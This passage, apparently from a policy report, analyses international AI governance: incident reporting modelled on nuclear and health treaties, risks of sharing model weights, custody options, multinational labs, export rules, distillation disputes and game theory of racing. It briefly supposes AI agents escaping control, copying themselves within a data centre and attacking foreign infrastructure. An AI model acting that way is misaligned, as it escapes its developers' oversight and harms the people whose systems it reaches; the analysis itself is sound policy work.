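| Confidential reports without penalties | 3 | 6% |
| The same, plus help worth 4 points | −1 | The government reports even if nobody would find out |

American aviation uses the first two rules together. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which removes names before it shares the lessons. If a pilot reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. A scheme for AI developers would need similar exceptions, or a company could escape responsibility for reckless testing by reporting it quickly.

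Help is most useful when the reporting state cannot contain the event alone. Hugging Face's difficulty with the American models suggests that one useful form of help is fast access to models that will assist a verified defender. This would be less useful to the United States, which already has the best models.

The company decides whether to report an incident to its government before the government can decide whether to tell other states, and the two may weigh different gains and losses. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to report, which is a small penalty for a company with billions in revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be much larger for such a company.

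For AI incidents, *q* varies widely. An agent that shuts down a foreign hospital leaves a victim who will investigate, but if an agent copies itself inside its developer's data centre, only the developer may be able to see the evidence. The Medicare portal case falls in between, because there was a victim but it apparently noticed nothing.

The same reasoning suggests that the US-China channel would probably carry news of accidents that have already crossed the border, but few of the near misses from which both countries could learn. If an escaped American AI agent damages China's power grid, China will see the damage and may take it for an attack. With *q* at 90% and *L* at 100, the expected loss is 90 from concealment and 10 from reporting, so Washington has a strong reason to report the accident. For a near miss inside a laboratory, with *q* at 2% and *L* at 50, the expected loss from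 concealment is only 1. *L* could also rise if states agreed on penalties for concealment and were willing to impose them.

### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told other countries nothing for nearly three days. On the morning of 28 April, workers arriving at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off radiation alarms, and the Swedes determined that the contamination came from elsewhere. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow about it. That evening, Soviet television broadcast a statement a few sentences long.

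This fits the model fairly well. The Soviet government had strong reasons not to report the accident, which exposed flaws in the reactor's design and embarrassed leaders who had promised more openness. It spoke the same day that Swedish instruments detected the radiation, which raised *q* to nearly 100%. The model explains the first two days less well. Soviet leaders could have foreseen that a radioactive cloud would reach somebody's detectors, so under the model they should have reported at once. Part of the reason they didn't is that the plant's managers at first told Moscow that the reactor was intact. Even a rational government will misjudge *q* if its own officials misinform it.

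Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl explosion. A state must notify countries the accident may affect "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and give the accident's nature, time and location. Each party names a contact point, and the IAEA's is open around the clock. The reporting state can mark information as confidential. On the same day, governments adopted a second convention, on assistance after an accident. Confidentiality and the prospect of help both reduce what a state stands to lose by reporting.

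The duty to report applies only when radiation has crossed or may cross a border in an amount that could matter for another country's safety. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106. Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded in 2019 that it probably came from the southern Urals, where Russia runs the Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied that Mayak was the source, and no state has admitted to a release. The levels over Europe were too low to harm health, so a government that stayed silent had a legal excuse and its losses, *L*, were small. Even with detectors all over the continent, a government may not report a release unless *L* is also large.

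### SARS and the 2005 health regulations

The first known cases of SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. China reported an outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 11 February 2003, after rumours had spread abroad. The virus reached a Hong Kong hotel ten days later, and guests carried it to several other countries. In April the Chinese military surgeon Jiang Yanyong told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more cases than the government admitted. China then raised Beijing's count about tenfold and dismissed the city's mayor and the national health minister. The disease killed 774 people worldwide.

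A new virus is easier to hide than a radioactive cloud, at least for a few weeks, because its first cases look like ordinary pneumonia. The chance of discovery, *q*, was low in November and rose with every infected traveller. China also had no international duty to report, because the rules of the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Today's AI reporting rules are similarly narrow, covering mostly deaths and catastrophes.

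The International Health Regulations of 2005 replaced the list of diseases with four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? A government that answers yes to any two must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. The questions for AI could be whether a system acted outside its developer's control, whether it reached systems abroad and whether it could do so again. Australia would then have had a right to be told about the Medicare breach, even though the effects were minor.

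The regulations also increase *q*. The WHO may act on reports from journalists, doctors or other states, and can ask the government concerned to verify them, with a first reply due within 24 hours. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the WHO picked up news of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, asked China about it on 1 January and received a reply on the 3rd. That was far faster than with SARS, but a government can admit that something happened and still hold back the most important fact about it. China did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

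The regulations were less successful at lowering *c*. Governments are not supposed to restrict travel and trade more than the science justifies, but the WHO cannot enforce this. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. South Africa's government complained that they were punishing it for its skill at sequencing viruses. An AI developer's home country could suffer similarly if foreign governments banned a model whenever someone reported an incident with it.

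### Speed, reach and candour

The EU is the only bloc with a working system for passing incident reports between members. Under its cybersecurity rules, operators of important services must send their national authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The authority must then inform other affected members without undue delay. The rules apply in all 27 countries, and the risk of fines encourages operators to be open about incidents. However, the system works only if the victim notices the attack. The AI Office also does not have to forward developers' reports to every member. Pax Silica and WAICO have no known equivalent.

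Allies can share more details. If an American agency knows which unpatched flaw an AI agent used, it can tell a British agency within hours, under secrecy rules that both have followed for decades. But this sharing starts only at the fourth step, after a company has told its government. Originator control, which requires the sender's permission before information is passed on, can then slow a warning to the hospital or bank that needs it.

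Ad hoc arrangements can reach the widest range of countries, including rivals. Their speed depends on having named contacts who answer, and their weakness is candour, because no country has to report anything. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. A short standard message would help protect that information. Two governments could tell each other that an accident happened, when and where, which reveals little and does not require explaining how the system works.

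The nuclear and health systems both rely on a body open to almost every state, and on detection that does not depend on whoever caused the incident. Roytburg reports that Dario Amodei asked the Security Council in September for something similar, with systems to verify governments' commitments followed by a global alert system, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting. For now, AI's closest equivalent to Forsmark's radiation alarms is the victims' own security staff. Governments could strengthen this detection by letting any state ask a developer's government whether a particular intrusion came from one of its companies' agents, and by requiring a first answer within a day. This would have helped Hugging Face more than Australia, which apparently did not know there had been an incident.

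## Sharing model weights

No government is known to have given another government the weights of a closed frontier model. Sharing weights hands over the model itself, which the recipient can then run without asking anyone, whereas test results and incident reports only describe it.

An ally might still want the weights, because they allow things that hosted access does not. A ministry could put secret documents into the model without sending them to a foreign company's computers, and the US government could not switch the model off. Testers could study what happens inside the model as it produces an answer, or retrain it to find abilities that its safeguards hide.

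### One leak is enough

Model weights keep working without further support from the state that shared them, unlike fighter jets, which eventually stop flying if the seller refuses to supply spare parts. If the two countries fall out, the ally can promise to delete the weights, but nobody can check that it has deleted every copy. Anyone who steals the weights can also train away the safeguards, which makes the stolen model more dangerous than the public one.

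A single leak is enough to put the weights beyond everyone's control, so the risk grows with the number of holders. If each of *n* holders independently has a chance *p* of a leak in a given year, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 2%, which is an illustration and not an estimate, the results are:

| Holders | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
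|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 18.3% |
| 29, the number of states that founded WAICO | 44.3% |

The risk also grows over time. Five holders who keep the weights for five years have a 40% chance of at least one leak, though a leak in the fifth year would do less damage because better models would exist by then.

In practice, some holders are less secure than others. If nine of ten holders each have a 1% chance of leaking the weights and the tenth has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one leak is 27%. Halving the risk at each of the nine careful holders lowers this only to 24%, while excluding the tenth lowers it to 9%.

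Leaks are also not independent, because thieves choose their targets. If a spy agency can make only one serious attempt a year, it will go after the weakest holder, and the group's risk is that holder's 20%, however careful the others are. Holders that use the same chips or software may also fail together. If ten holders with a 2% risk each always failed together, the chance of a leak would be 2%, compared with 18.3% if they failed independently. In practice, though, a shared flaw gives a thief ten places to exploit it and probably raises every holder's risk.

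Of all the holders of a model's weights, the developer may be the least secure. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the best state hackers. Some companies have tightened their security since.

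If a developer has a 20% risk and an ally has a 2% risk, giving the ally a copy raises the total from 20% to 21.6%. If the developer has a 1% risk, sharing with the same ally roughly triples the total, to 3%. The security argument against sharing with a careful ally is weak while developers are careless, and gets stronger as their security improves.

### Six ways to share a model

Governments can give partners some access to a model without handing over its weights. The arrangements below are listed roughly in order of how much they expose the weights, from least to most.

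| | Who can use the model? | Who can withdraw it? | Who can inspect the weights? | Who could steal them? | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Approved users | The developer or its government | The developer | Intruders and the developer's staff | Yes, widely |
| Testing at the developer's site | Visiting testers | The developer or its government | Visitors, within agreed limits | The same people, plus a dishonest visitor | Feasible, but no known case between states |
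| Copy in a secure facility on allied soil | The ally, within agreed limits | The developer, if its locks hold | Whoever controls the machines | The same people, plus the host state | Commercially, but not known between governments |
| Joint custody | Members acting together | Any member whose consent is necessary | Members acting together | A member that breaks the locks | Only proposed |
| Jointly owned laboratory | The owners, under its rules | The owners, if they kept the model hosted | Its staff | Insiders, intruders and member states | Announced, not yet operating |
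| Open release | Anyone with the hardware | Nobody | Anyone | Nobody needs to | Yes, widely |

**Testing at the developer's site** would resemble how experts examine secret source code in American patent cases, on a computer without an internet connection. Foreign testers would work on the company's machines and take no files away. The company would have to search the testers, because a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The testers would have to trust the company not to record their test questions. This would suit an evaluation lasting a few weeks, but not a health service that needs the model every day.

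**A copy on allied soil** would have commercial precedents. American cloud companies already run closed models in European data centres, under their own control. Google also sells a version of its Gemini models that runs on machines in the customer's building, cut off from the internet, and Singaporean government agencies were among the first users. An agreement between governments could add inspections and a rule about who may enter the building.

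The United States has kept nuclear bombs at European air bases since the 1950s on similar terms. The host supplies the base, while American troops guard the bombs and control the codes. Guards will notice if a bomb disappears, but a thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place, so the first sign of a theft might be a foreign model that behaves much like the stolen one.

**Joint custody** would mean that no single state could run or release the model. States could start by encrypting the weights and dividing the key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a key so that, for example, any two of three states can rebuild it but one alone learns nothing about it. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each state receives one other point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, while a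 line through only one point could cross the axis at any height.

This protects the weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy them. Joint custody therefore also needs hardware that works only with the members' approval. Belfield describes a possible version, multiparty control, in which the chips for a large training run would start only after all parties had cryptographically approved it. The same idea could apply to running a finished model, but engineers would first have to build it into chips without making them slow, costly or insecure.

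Members would also have to agree on how many approvals are needed to use the model. If all three must approve, one member can block its use during a cyberattack on the other two. If two approvals are enough, two members can shut out the third, which joined to avoid that.

### Plans for a multinational developer

Countries without a frontier developer could train their own model together instead of asking for someone else's weights. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for "bridge powers", countries with significant talent, data and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the plan, and its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio.

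They argue that if these countries rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can cut them off, misuse their data or keep the best versions for itself. But if the countries avoid those models, their economies and armed forces fall behind.

Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so ten countries can split a bill that none could pay alone. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware and energy for a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025. They expect the computers for such a run to cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. They warn that these figures are uncertain, and a developer must pay for many experiments as well as the successful run.

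They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. The number makes recruitment look easier than it would be, because it includes people who grew up in France or Canada and have spent their careers in California.

The plan does not settle who would hold the weights. The founding members could license the model, run it centrally, publish it or combine these options. The choice would greatly affect security, because if ten members each had a copy, there would be ten holders to secure instead of one central host. However, Abecassis and colleagues think that a group of states with different interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold a model from everyone else.

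*Access is Not Safety*, by Andersson Lipcsey and Hatz, who also co-wrote the blueprint, restated the case in August 2026, after the June cut-off of Anthropic's models and the July break-in at Hugging Face. They argue that even guaranteed access would give Europe no say in how a company trains and tests its models, and that much of the danger arises at those stages. They concede that a partnership would not automatically be safer, and that Europe has only about a tenth of the American computing power for AI. Distributed training would let data centres in several countries work on the same model, but nobody has demonstrated the newest methods at the largest scale. Distributed training would also give thieves more targets, because each site typically holds a working copy of the weights.

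#### An American-led partnership

In 2024, Belfield proposed a different group, made up of the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. It would be modelled on the F-35 fighter jet programme, in which partner countries belong to one of three tiers. A country's tier reflects how much it pays, how much technology it receives and how soon it gets its aircraft.

Belfield ranked this partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. It came first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. It came last on feasibility, and second on security because a single government can control staff and buildings more strictly. These rankings are one researcher's judgements. Belfield excluded China because the risk of espionage and theft of the model would be too high.

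The F-35 programme also shows that a junior partner can be expelled. The United States removed Turkey in 2019 because it had bought Russian air-defence missiles, although Turkey was a NATO ally and had already paid more than a billion dollars. Since June 2026, allies have had even more reason to ask what would happen to their share of a jointly funded model if Washington changed its mind. A copy of the weights on their own soil would be a better guarantee than a promise of hosted access, but it would also increase the number of states holding the weights.

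#### Why a coalition might fall apart

Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that a coalition without the United States would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for roughly three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips and the data centres to house them. The plan also sets aside $80 billion, which Leicht calls "a package of bribes", to keep the support of voters and local industries.

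The United States would also have good reason to buy off members one at a time. Leicht imagines it offering Britain large data centres and an exemption from export controls, and doubts that a British government would refuse. Japan and South Korea seem unlikely to be reliable members because they depend on American military protection. That leaves the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely core.

Leicht's remedy is for members to commit most of their money, staff and computing power irreversibly in advance, so that a member that left early would lose its investment. If the United States stopped selling chips to the project, the coalition would withhold things that the American chip industry needs, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. Leicht admits that this threat is very risky, because it uses up leverage that the countries might want for something else.

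The two plans differ on what happens if a coalition falls short of the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues think members would still gain researchers, data and computing capacity. Leicht thinks a model a few months behind is not worth a project of this kind, because it would offer little protection if the United States withheld its best models, and buying access would be much cheaper if it did not.

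This seems too strict. The June controls lasted less than three weeks, and a reliable model six months behind the frontier would have kept many European businesses working through them. But countries can already use Chinese open-weight models as a backup for little more than the cost of running them. A coalition would have to show that its own model was worth the extra money, perhaps because its members could trust how it was trained. Leicht predicts that no group of governments will pay for the full project, and events up to December 2026 mostly support this.

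### What governments had started by December 2026

The European Future AI Initiative is the closest thing to a jointly owned laboratory. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched it in Paris on 2 December 2026 with the European Commission's support, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*. The states plan to form a consortium that will pool computing power and own a non-profit laboratory, which will hire researchers and choose projects. Neither body exists yet, and the organisers expect work to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

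The French president's office values the first phase at more than €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from private partners such as the American chipmaker AMD. Part of this will be computing time and engineering help instead of cash. The seven governments are also considering contributing 100 million hours of processor time a year, the equivalent of about 11,400 processors running continuously. Leicht's plan involves three million chips.

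The laboratory will work on models of the physical world, new training methods and tools for science, rather than try to copy ChatGPT. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* describes this work as going beyond today's large language models. This focus makes the small budget easier to defend, but it also means the project would not replace American models soon.

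The founders say they want both open science and spin-off companies. They have not decided how to license the laboratory's models or whether to publish the weights. If they publish everything, they won't need custody rules, but they will have nothing exclusive to offer members.

Other governments have put money into companies, research and computers:

- In June 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with 400 billion parameters in all 24 official EU languages, according to AI Central's *Sovereign Compute* (2026). It gets up to 2.5% of the capacity of Europe's shared supercomputers for a year.
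- Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million in September to LawZero (2026), a non-profit in Montreal that Bengio founded. It aims to build an AI that gives reliable answers without pursuing goals of its own.
- Canada will invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, which is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha, Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* reports. Private investors, including Nvidia, are taking part, and Cohere will stay Canadian.
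- Canada has also joined the EU's supercomputing network, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. Its researchers and companies can apply to use JUPITER, a powerful machine in Germany.

Governments evidently find it easier to pool computers than models. A country can stop lending computing time, and the borrower cannot copy the machine. None of these projects comes close to the blueprint's aim of a jointly governed frontier model, and the United States and its allies have not announced anything like Belfield's partnership.

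### American export rules

A state that wants to stop its companies from sharing weights abroad can require an export licence. The Biden administration tried this in January 2025, in the same rule that sorted countries into tiers for chip exports. The requirement would have been the first export control on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls* (2025).

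The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that companies would have needed a licence to send the weights to any country, and that officials would normally have refused one except for a list of favoured destinations. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on chips subject to American export law. The Commerce Department believed that no existing model had crossed the rule's threshold.

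Published weights were exempt from the licence requirement. A company would have needed a licence to send a closed model to one laboratory in Brazil, but not to publish the same model for anyone to download. The exemption made some sense, because a licence cannot keep a public file secret. The rule also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than the most powerful open model, so each larger open release, including a Chinese one, could have exempted more American models.

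The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply, and did not enforce it. It formally withdrew the rule only in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule deals with chips and rented computing power. Suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will give Chinese companies, or companies from certain other countries, remote access to more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the requirement also covers remote access used to train or supply models for those companies.

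The United States has therefore never enforced a general rule on exporting weights, but it has shown that it can act against a single company. The June 2026 order to Anthropic treated even hosted access as an export. Lawyers cited in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) consider this a new and disputable use of the law. An allied government could have read the conditions for getting a licence in the 2025 rule, but it has no such guide when the order is a letter to one company.

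### Chinese weights, without an agreement

Any government can download a Chinese model that is some months behind the frontier. In June 2026 Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets others use, alter and sell it. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Moonshot followed with Kimi K3 in July.

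The National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models processed about 61% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, but the figures show that cheap, downloadable models can compete with better ones.

An open release gives a state outside the main alliances most of what a sharing agreement would. The state can test the model, adapt it to its own language and keep running it if relations with China break down. Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO has offered its members as much. But the state gets no promise of the next version, no help if something goes wrong and no say in how the developer trained the model. It also needs a server with several expensive chips to run a model of this size. The November rule requires a licence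 to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless an American company owns the buyer.

Open release also makes custody rules pointless for the released model, because criminals can download it as easily as governments can. The rules still matter for more capable models that remain closed. If the strongest closed model is six months ahead of open models in hacking, careful custody gives defenders up to six months to fix the vulnerabilities it can exploit, and a leak would end that period early.

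### Copying a model through its answers

Even if the weights are perfectly secure, a developer can still train another model on the original model's answers, which is called distillation. The copy is imperfect because the answers reveal less than the weights do. But distillation can save the developer much of the work of finding out what good answers look like.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Chinese laboratories had held 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a company that looks at one account at a time may see nothing unusual. Blocking suspicious accounts also does not stop developers from buying records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, a practice described in Tom's Hardware's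 *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September 2026, in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The agencies said the companies had copied abilities from leading American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They described requests sent by many routes to get around restrictions, and premium subscriptions bought in bulk for developer teams to share, Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI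 accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

On 9 September, the day after the advisory, China's commerce ministry called the American agencies' claims groundless and without legal basis. It said distillation was a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance.

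The ministry is right that distillation is common. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model to generate some of its early training data. But Moonshot had published that model's weights, whereas the American companies forbid this use of their closed models. The ministry also defends distillation in general without answering the specific claim about evading restrictions. The companies' account records could settle much of that dispute, but outsiders cannot inspect them. It is even harder to tell how much distillation contributed to a model such as Kimi K3, because Chinese developers also have skilled researchers and their own methods.

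Hosted access is the safest arrangement for the weights themselves, but it leaves a model open to distillation, in which a copier trains another model on its answers. Every new group of users gives a copier more accounts to hide among. A developer can reduce the risk by checking identities, limiting bulk use and keeping its best model for a few approved organisations, though this last measure also shuts out allies without approval. Leicht expects followers to struggle if American companies restrict access in this way, because they cannot train on the answers of a model they cannot reach.

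## When states keep an agreement and when they defect

No court can make the United States keep its models open to British testers, or make China report an escaped AI agent. So an agreement between states has to be self-enforcing, meaning each member prefers keeping it to breaking it, given how the others will respond. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps show when that is likely.

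### Cheating once and meeting again

Suppose two states have agreed to let outsiders test every large model before its developer uses it. In each period, each state can keep the agreement or secretly break it (defect). Each gets 3 points if both keep it and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single period, this is a prisoner's dilemma: each state does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each.

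States that expect to meet again have more to lose by cheating. Let δ be the weight a state puts on the next period relative to the present one. δ is high if the government is patient and expects the agreement to survive. Suppose each state cooperates until the other cheats, and never afterwards. A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every period, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later period, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when δ ≥ 0.5.

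This assumes that the victim notices at once. A state that cheats undetected for *k* periods collects 5 in each, and the condition becomes δ ≥ 0.5<sup>1/*k*</sup>, which is 0.71 for two periods and 0.84 for four. The Soviet Union kept a large secret programme after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, and Western governments had suspicions but little solid evidence until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. With a delay of 14 years, δ would have to be at least 0.95 a year. AI develops faster than biological weapons did. If the gap between American and Chinese models is two to eight months, a state that cheats undetected for a year could gain more than the whole gap.

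The threat never to cooperate again is also too harsh when mistakes happen. If monitoring wrongly signals a breach in 5% of years, the chance of at least one false alarm within ten years is 40%. Under a milder rule, a state that cheats must comply for as long as it cheated while the other side suspends its own obligations, and then both resume cooperation.

Punishment works best when a state can bear being cheated once. Lipson, in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984), cites Robert Jervis's view that cooperation is easiest when a state loses little from being exploited but a lot if cooperation collapses. Lipson thought such cases were more common in economics than in security. An exchange of incident reports fits this description fairly well, because a state that reports honestly to a partner that doesn't report suffers some embarrassment and can stop reporting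 the next month. A halt to training doesn't fit, because the state that stopped may fall permanently behind.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled cooperation as a negotiation followed by a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this model, the more states value the future, the easier it is to deter cheating, but the harder it is to reach an agreement, because the terms matter more to them and they hold out for better ones. A permanent cap on training runs set at today's American level would suit Washington far better than Beijing. A one-year cap would give both less reason to hold out, but also less to lose by cheating near the end.

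### A decisive lead and a shared disaster

In a repeated game, the victim can still punish the cheat in the next round. That might not hold with powerful AI if one state could cheat briefly and gain such a lead that the other could no longer hurt it.

Suppose that a state that cheats for one period has a probability *p* of winning for good and continuing to get 5. Otherwise it gets 1 forever, as before. Cooperation then needs δ ≥ 0.5/(1 − *p*). At *p* = 25%, the minimum δ rises to 0.67. At 50% it reaches 1, so even an almost perfectly patient state would cheat. The calculation depends on what governments believe, so a minister who is wrongly convinced that a lead would be decisive is as hard to restrain as one who is right.

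Fear of a disaster that would hit both states has the opposite effect. Suppose that if either state races, there is a 20% chance of losing control of an AI system, and that each state then ends up with −10 instead of its usual payoff. The payoffs from a single period, for the state choosing between the rows, are now:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −2 |
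| Race | 2 | −1.2 |

Racing against a state that holds back now earns 2, which is less than the 3 from holding back too. But if the other state races anyway, the danger is already there, and racing loses slightly less than holding back. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A state in this position will hold back if it has good evidence that its rival is doing the same, so verification is useful even without the threat of punishment.

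### How many states can hold together

Many agreements have more than two members, and some of their benefits reach countries that never joined. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) studied this problem with climate change and the ozone layer in mind. Preventing AI agents from escaping poses a similar problem, since an escaped agent can attack computers in any country.

Suppose each of ten equal states can spend 3.5 on safety measures that give every one of the ten a benefit of 1.

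| States that pay | Each payer gets | Each of the others gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

The ten states' combined payoff is highest when all of them contribute, but a state that leaves the group raises its own payoff from 6.5 to 9. The other nine can't credibly threaten to stop contributing in response, because each of them would lose 5.5 by doing so.

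Only a group of four is stable. If one of the four leaves, the remaining three would each lose 0.5 by paying, so they stop, and the state that left gets 0 instead of 0.5. A fifth state has no reason to join, because it gets 4 outside and would get 1.5 inside. In general, the stable group size is the smallest whole number above the cost of paying divided by the benefit to each state, which is 3.5/1 here.

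If the measures cost 9.5 instead, all ten states stay in the agreement under the same rule, because a single departure would make it pointless for the rest to continue. But the ten would then gain only 5 in total, compared with 65 at the lower cost. Barrett concludes that a large group can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it. In his model, two states can always sustain it if they are patient enough, but even three may be too many.

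He reaches almost the same result when he lets the game repeat and allows members to renegotiate. After a breach, states that had threatened to stop cooperating for good would all prefer to drop the threat and resume cooperating, and a potential cheat knows this. The group therefore has to be small enough that its members would rather punish than forgive.

In the model, free-riding is also a bigger problem than breaking promises. States mostly obey the treaties they join, but they can decline to join or leave after giving notice. A member can do no more harm by cheating than by leaving, so a group that can deter members from leaving can also deter them from cheating.

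Barrett's theory assumes that all states are alike, but in AI they are far from it. An agreement on training would be ruined if the United States or China stayed out, but today it would hardly matter if a small country with no frontier developer did. The theory is a better guide to work that many countries could share, such as funding a common testing centre, where it predicts that a few governments will pay and the rest will use the results without contributing.

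### Benefits for members only

The group of four is so small because outsiders get the same benefits as members without contributing. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade in those chemicals with non-members. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, credits these restrictions, together with payments to poorer countries, for the treaty's near-universal membership. Russia threatened not to comply but backed down when the other parties signalled that they would restrict trade.

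In the ten-state example, a contribution costs a state 3.5 and returns 1 to it, a net cost of 2.5. If members also receive a benefit worth more than 2.5 that outsiders cannot get, every state gains by joining, however many others have joined.

The extra benefit often depends on the size of the group. Suppose it is worth 0.5 for each other member. A state that joins three others gets an extra 1.5, which is less than the 2.5 it otherwise loses by joining, so it stays out. A state that joins six others gets an extra 3 and gains by joining, as does every state after it. The group could therefore stay tiny or grow to include every state. One solution is a clause that starts the agreement only when enough states have signed, so that no state loses by joining early.

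Larger groups of states don't necessarily achieve more. In *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, adding trade to a standard climate model made much larger groups stable, but they did not bring correspondingly large cuts in emissions.

An AI agreement could reserve chips, hosted access to models, early test results and some warnings for its members, but outsiders would also benefit from the lower risk of a disaster. Withholding warnings from outsiders is risky for members, because attackers can use an outsider's unprotected computers against them. Most of the valuable benefits belong to the United States. If it supplies the chips and models, it decides who is a member in good standing, and nobody can cut it off from its own technology when it breaks the rules.

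### How dangerous a race must be before restraint pays

Several recent papers apply this reasoning to AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide once whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all economically relevant work. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Winning without a catastrophe has a payoff of 1, and the loser's payoff depends on how far the winner can dominate it. In a catastrophe, each state loses *C*, which can be greater than 1.

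For two equally capable states, their formulas give these minimum values of *C*:

| | Enough to make a mutual pause stable | Enough to make a state pause even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, and a small advantage usually decides the race | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets nothing, but the result is less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser still gets 0.3, and a small advantage usually decides the race | 0.8 | 5.9 |

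If governments think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good, equal rivals in the first row can keep a pause but may also end up racing, as in the stag hunt. If they think it would be less than 1.6 times as bad, both race. A pause is easier to sustain when it is uncertain who would win, or when losing would be less bad. A leading state could make losing less bad by promising to share the benefits.

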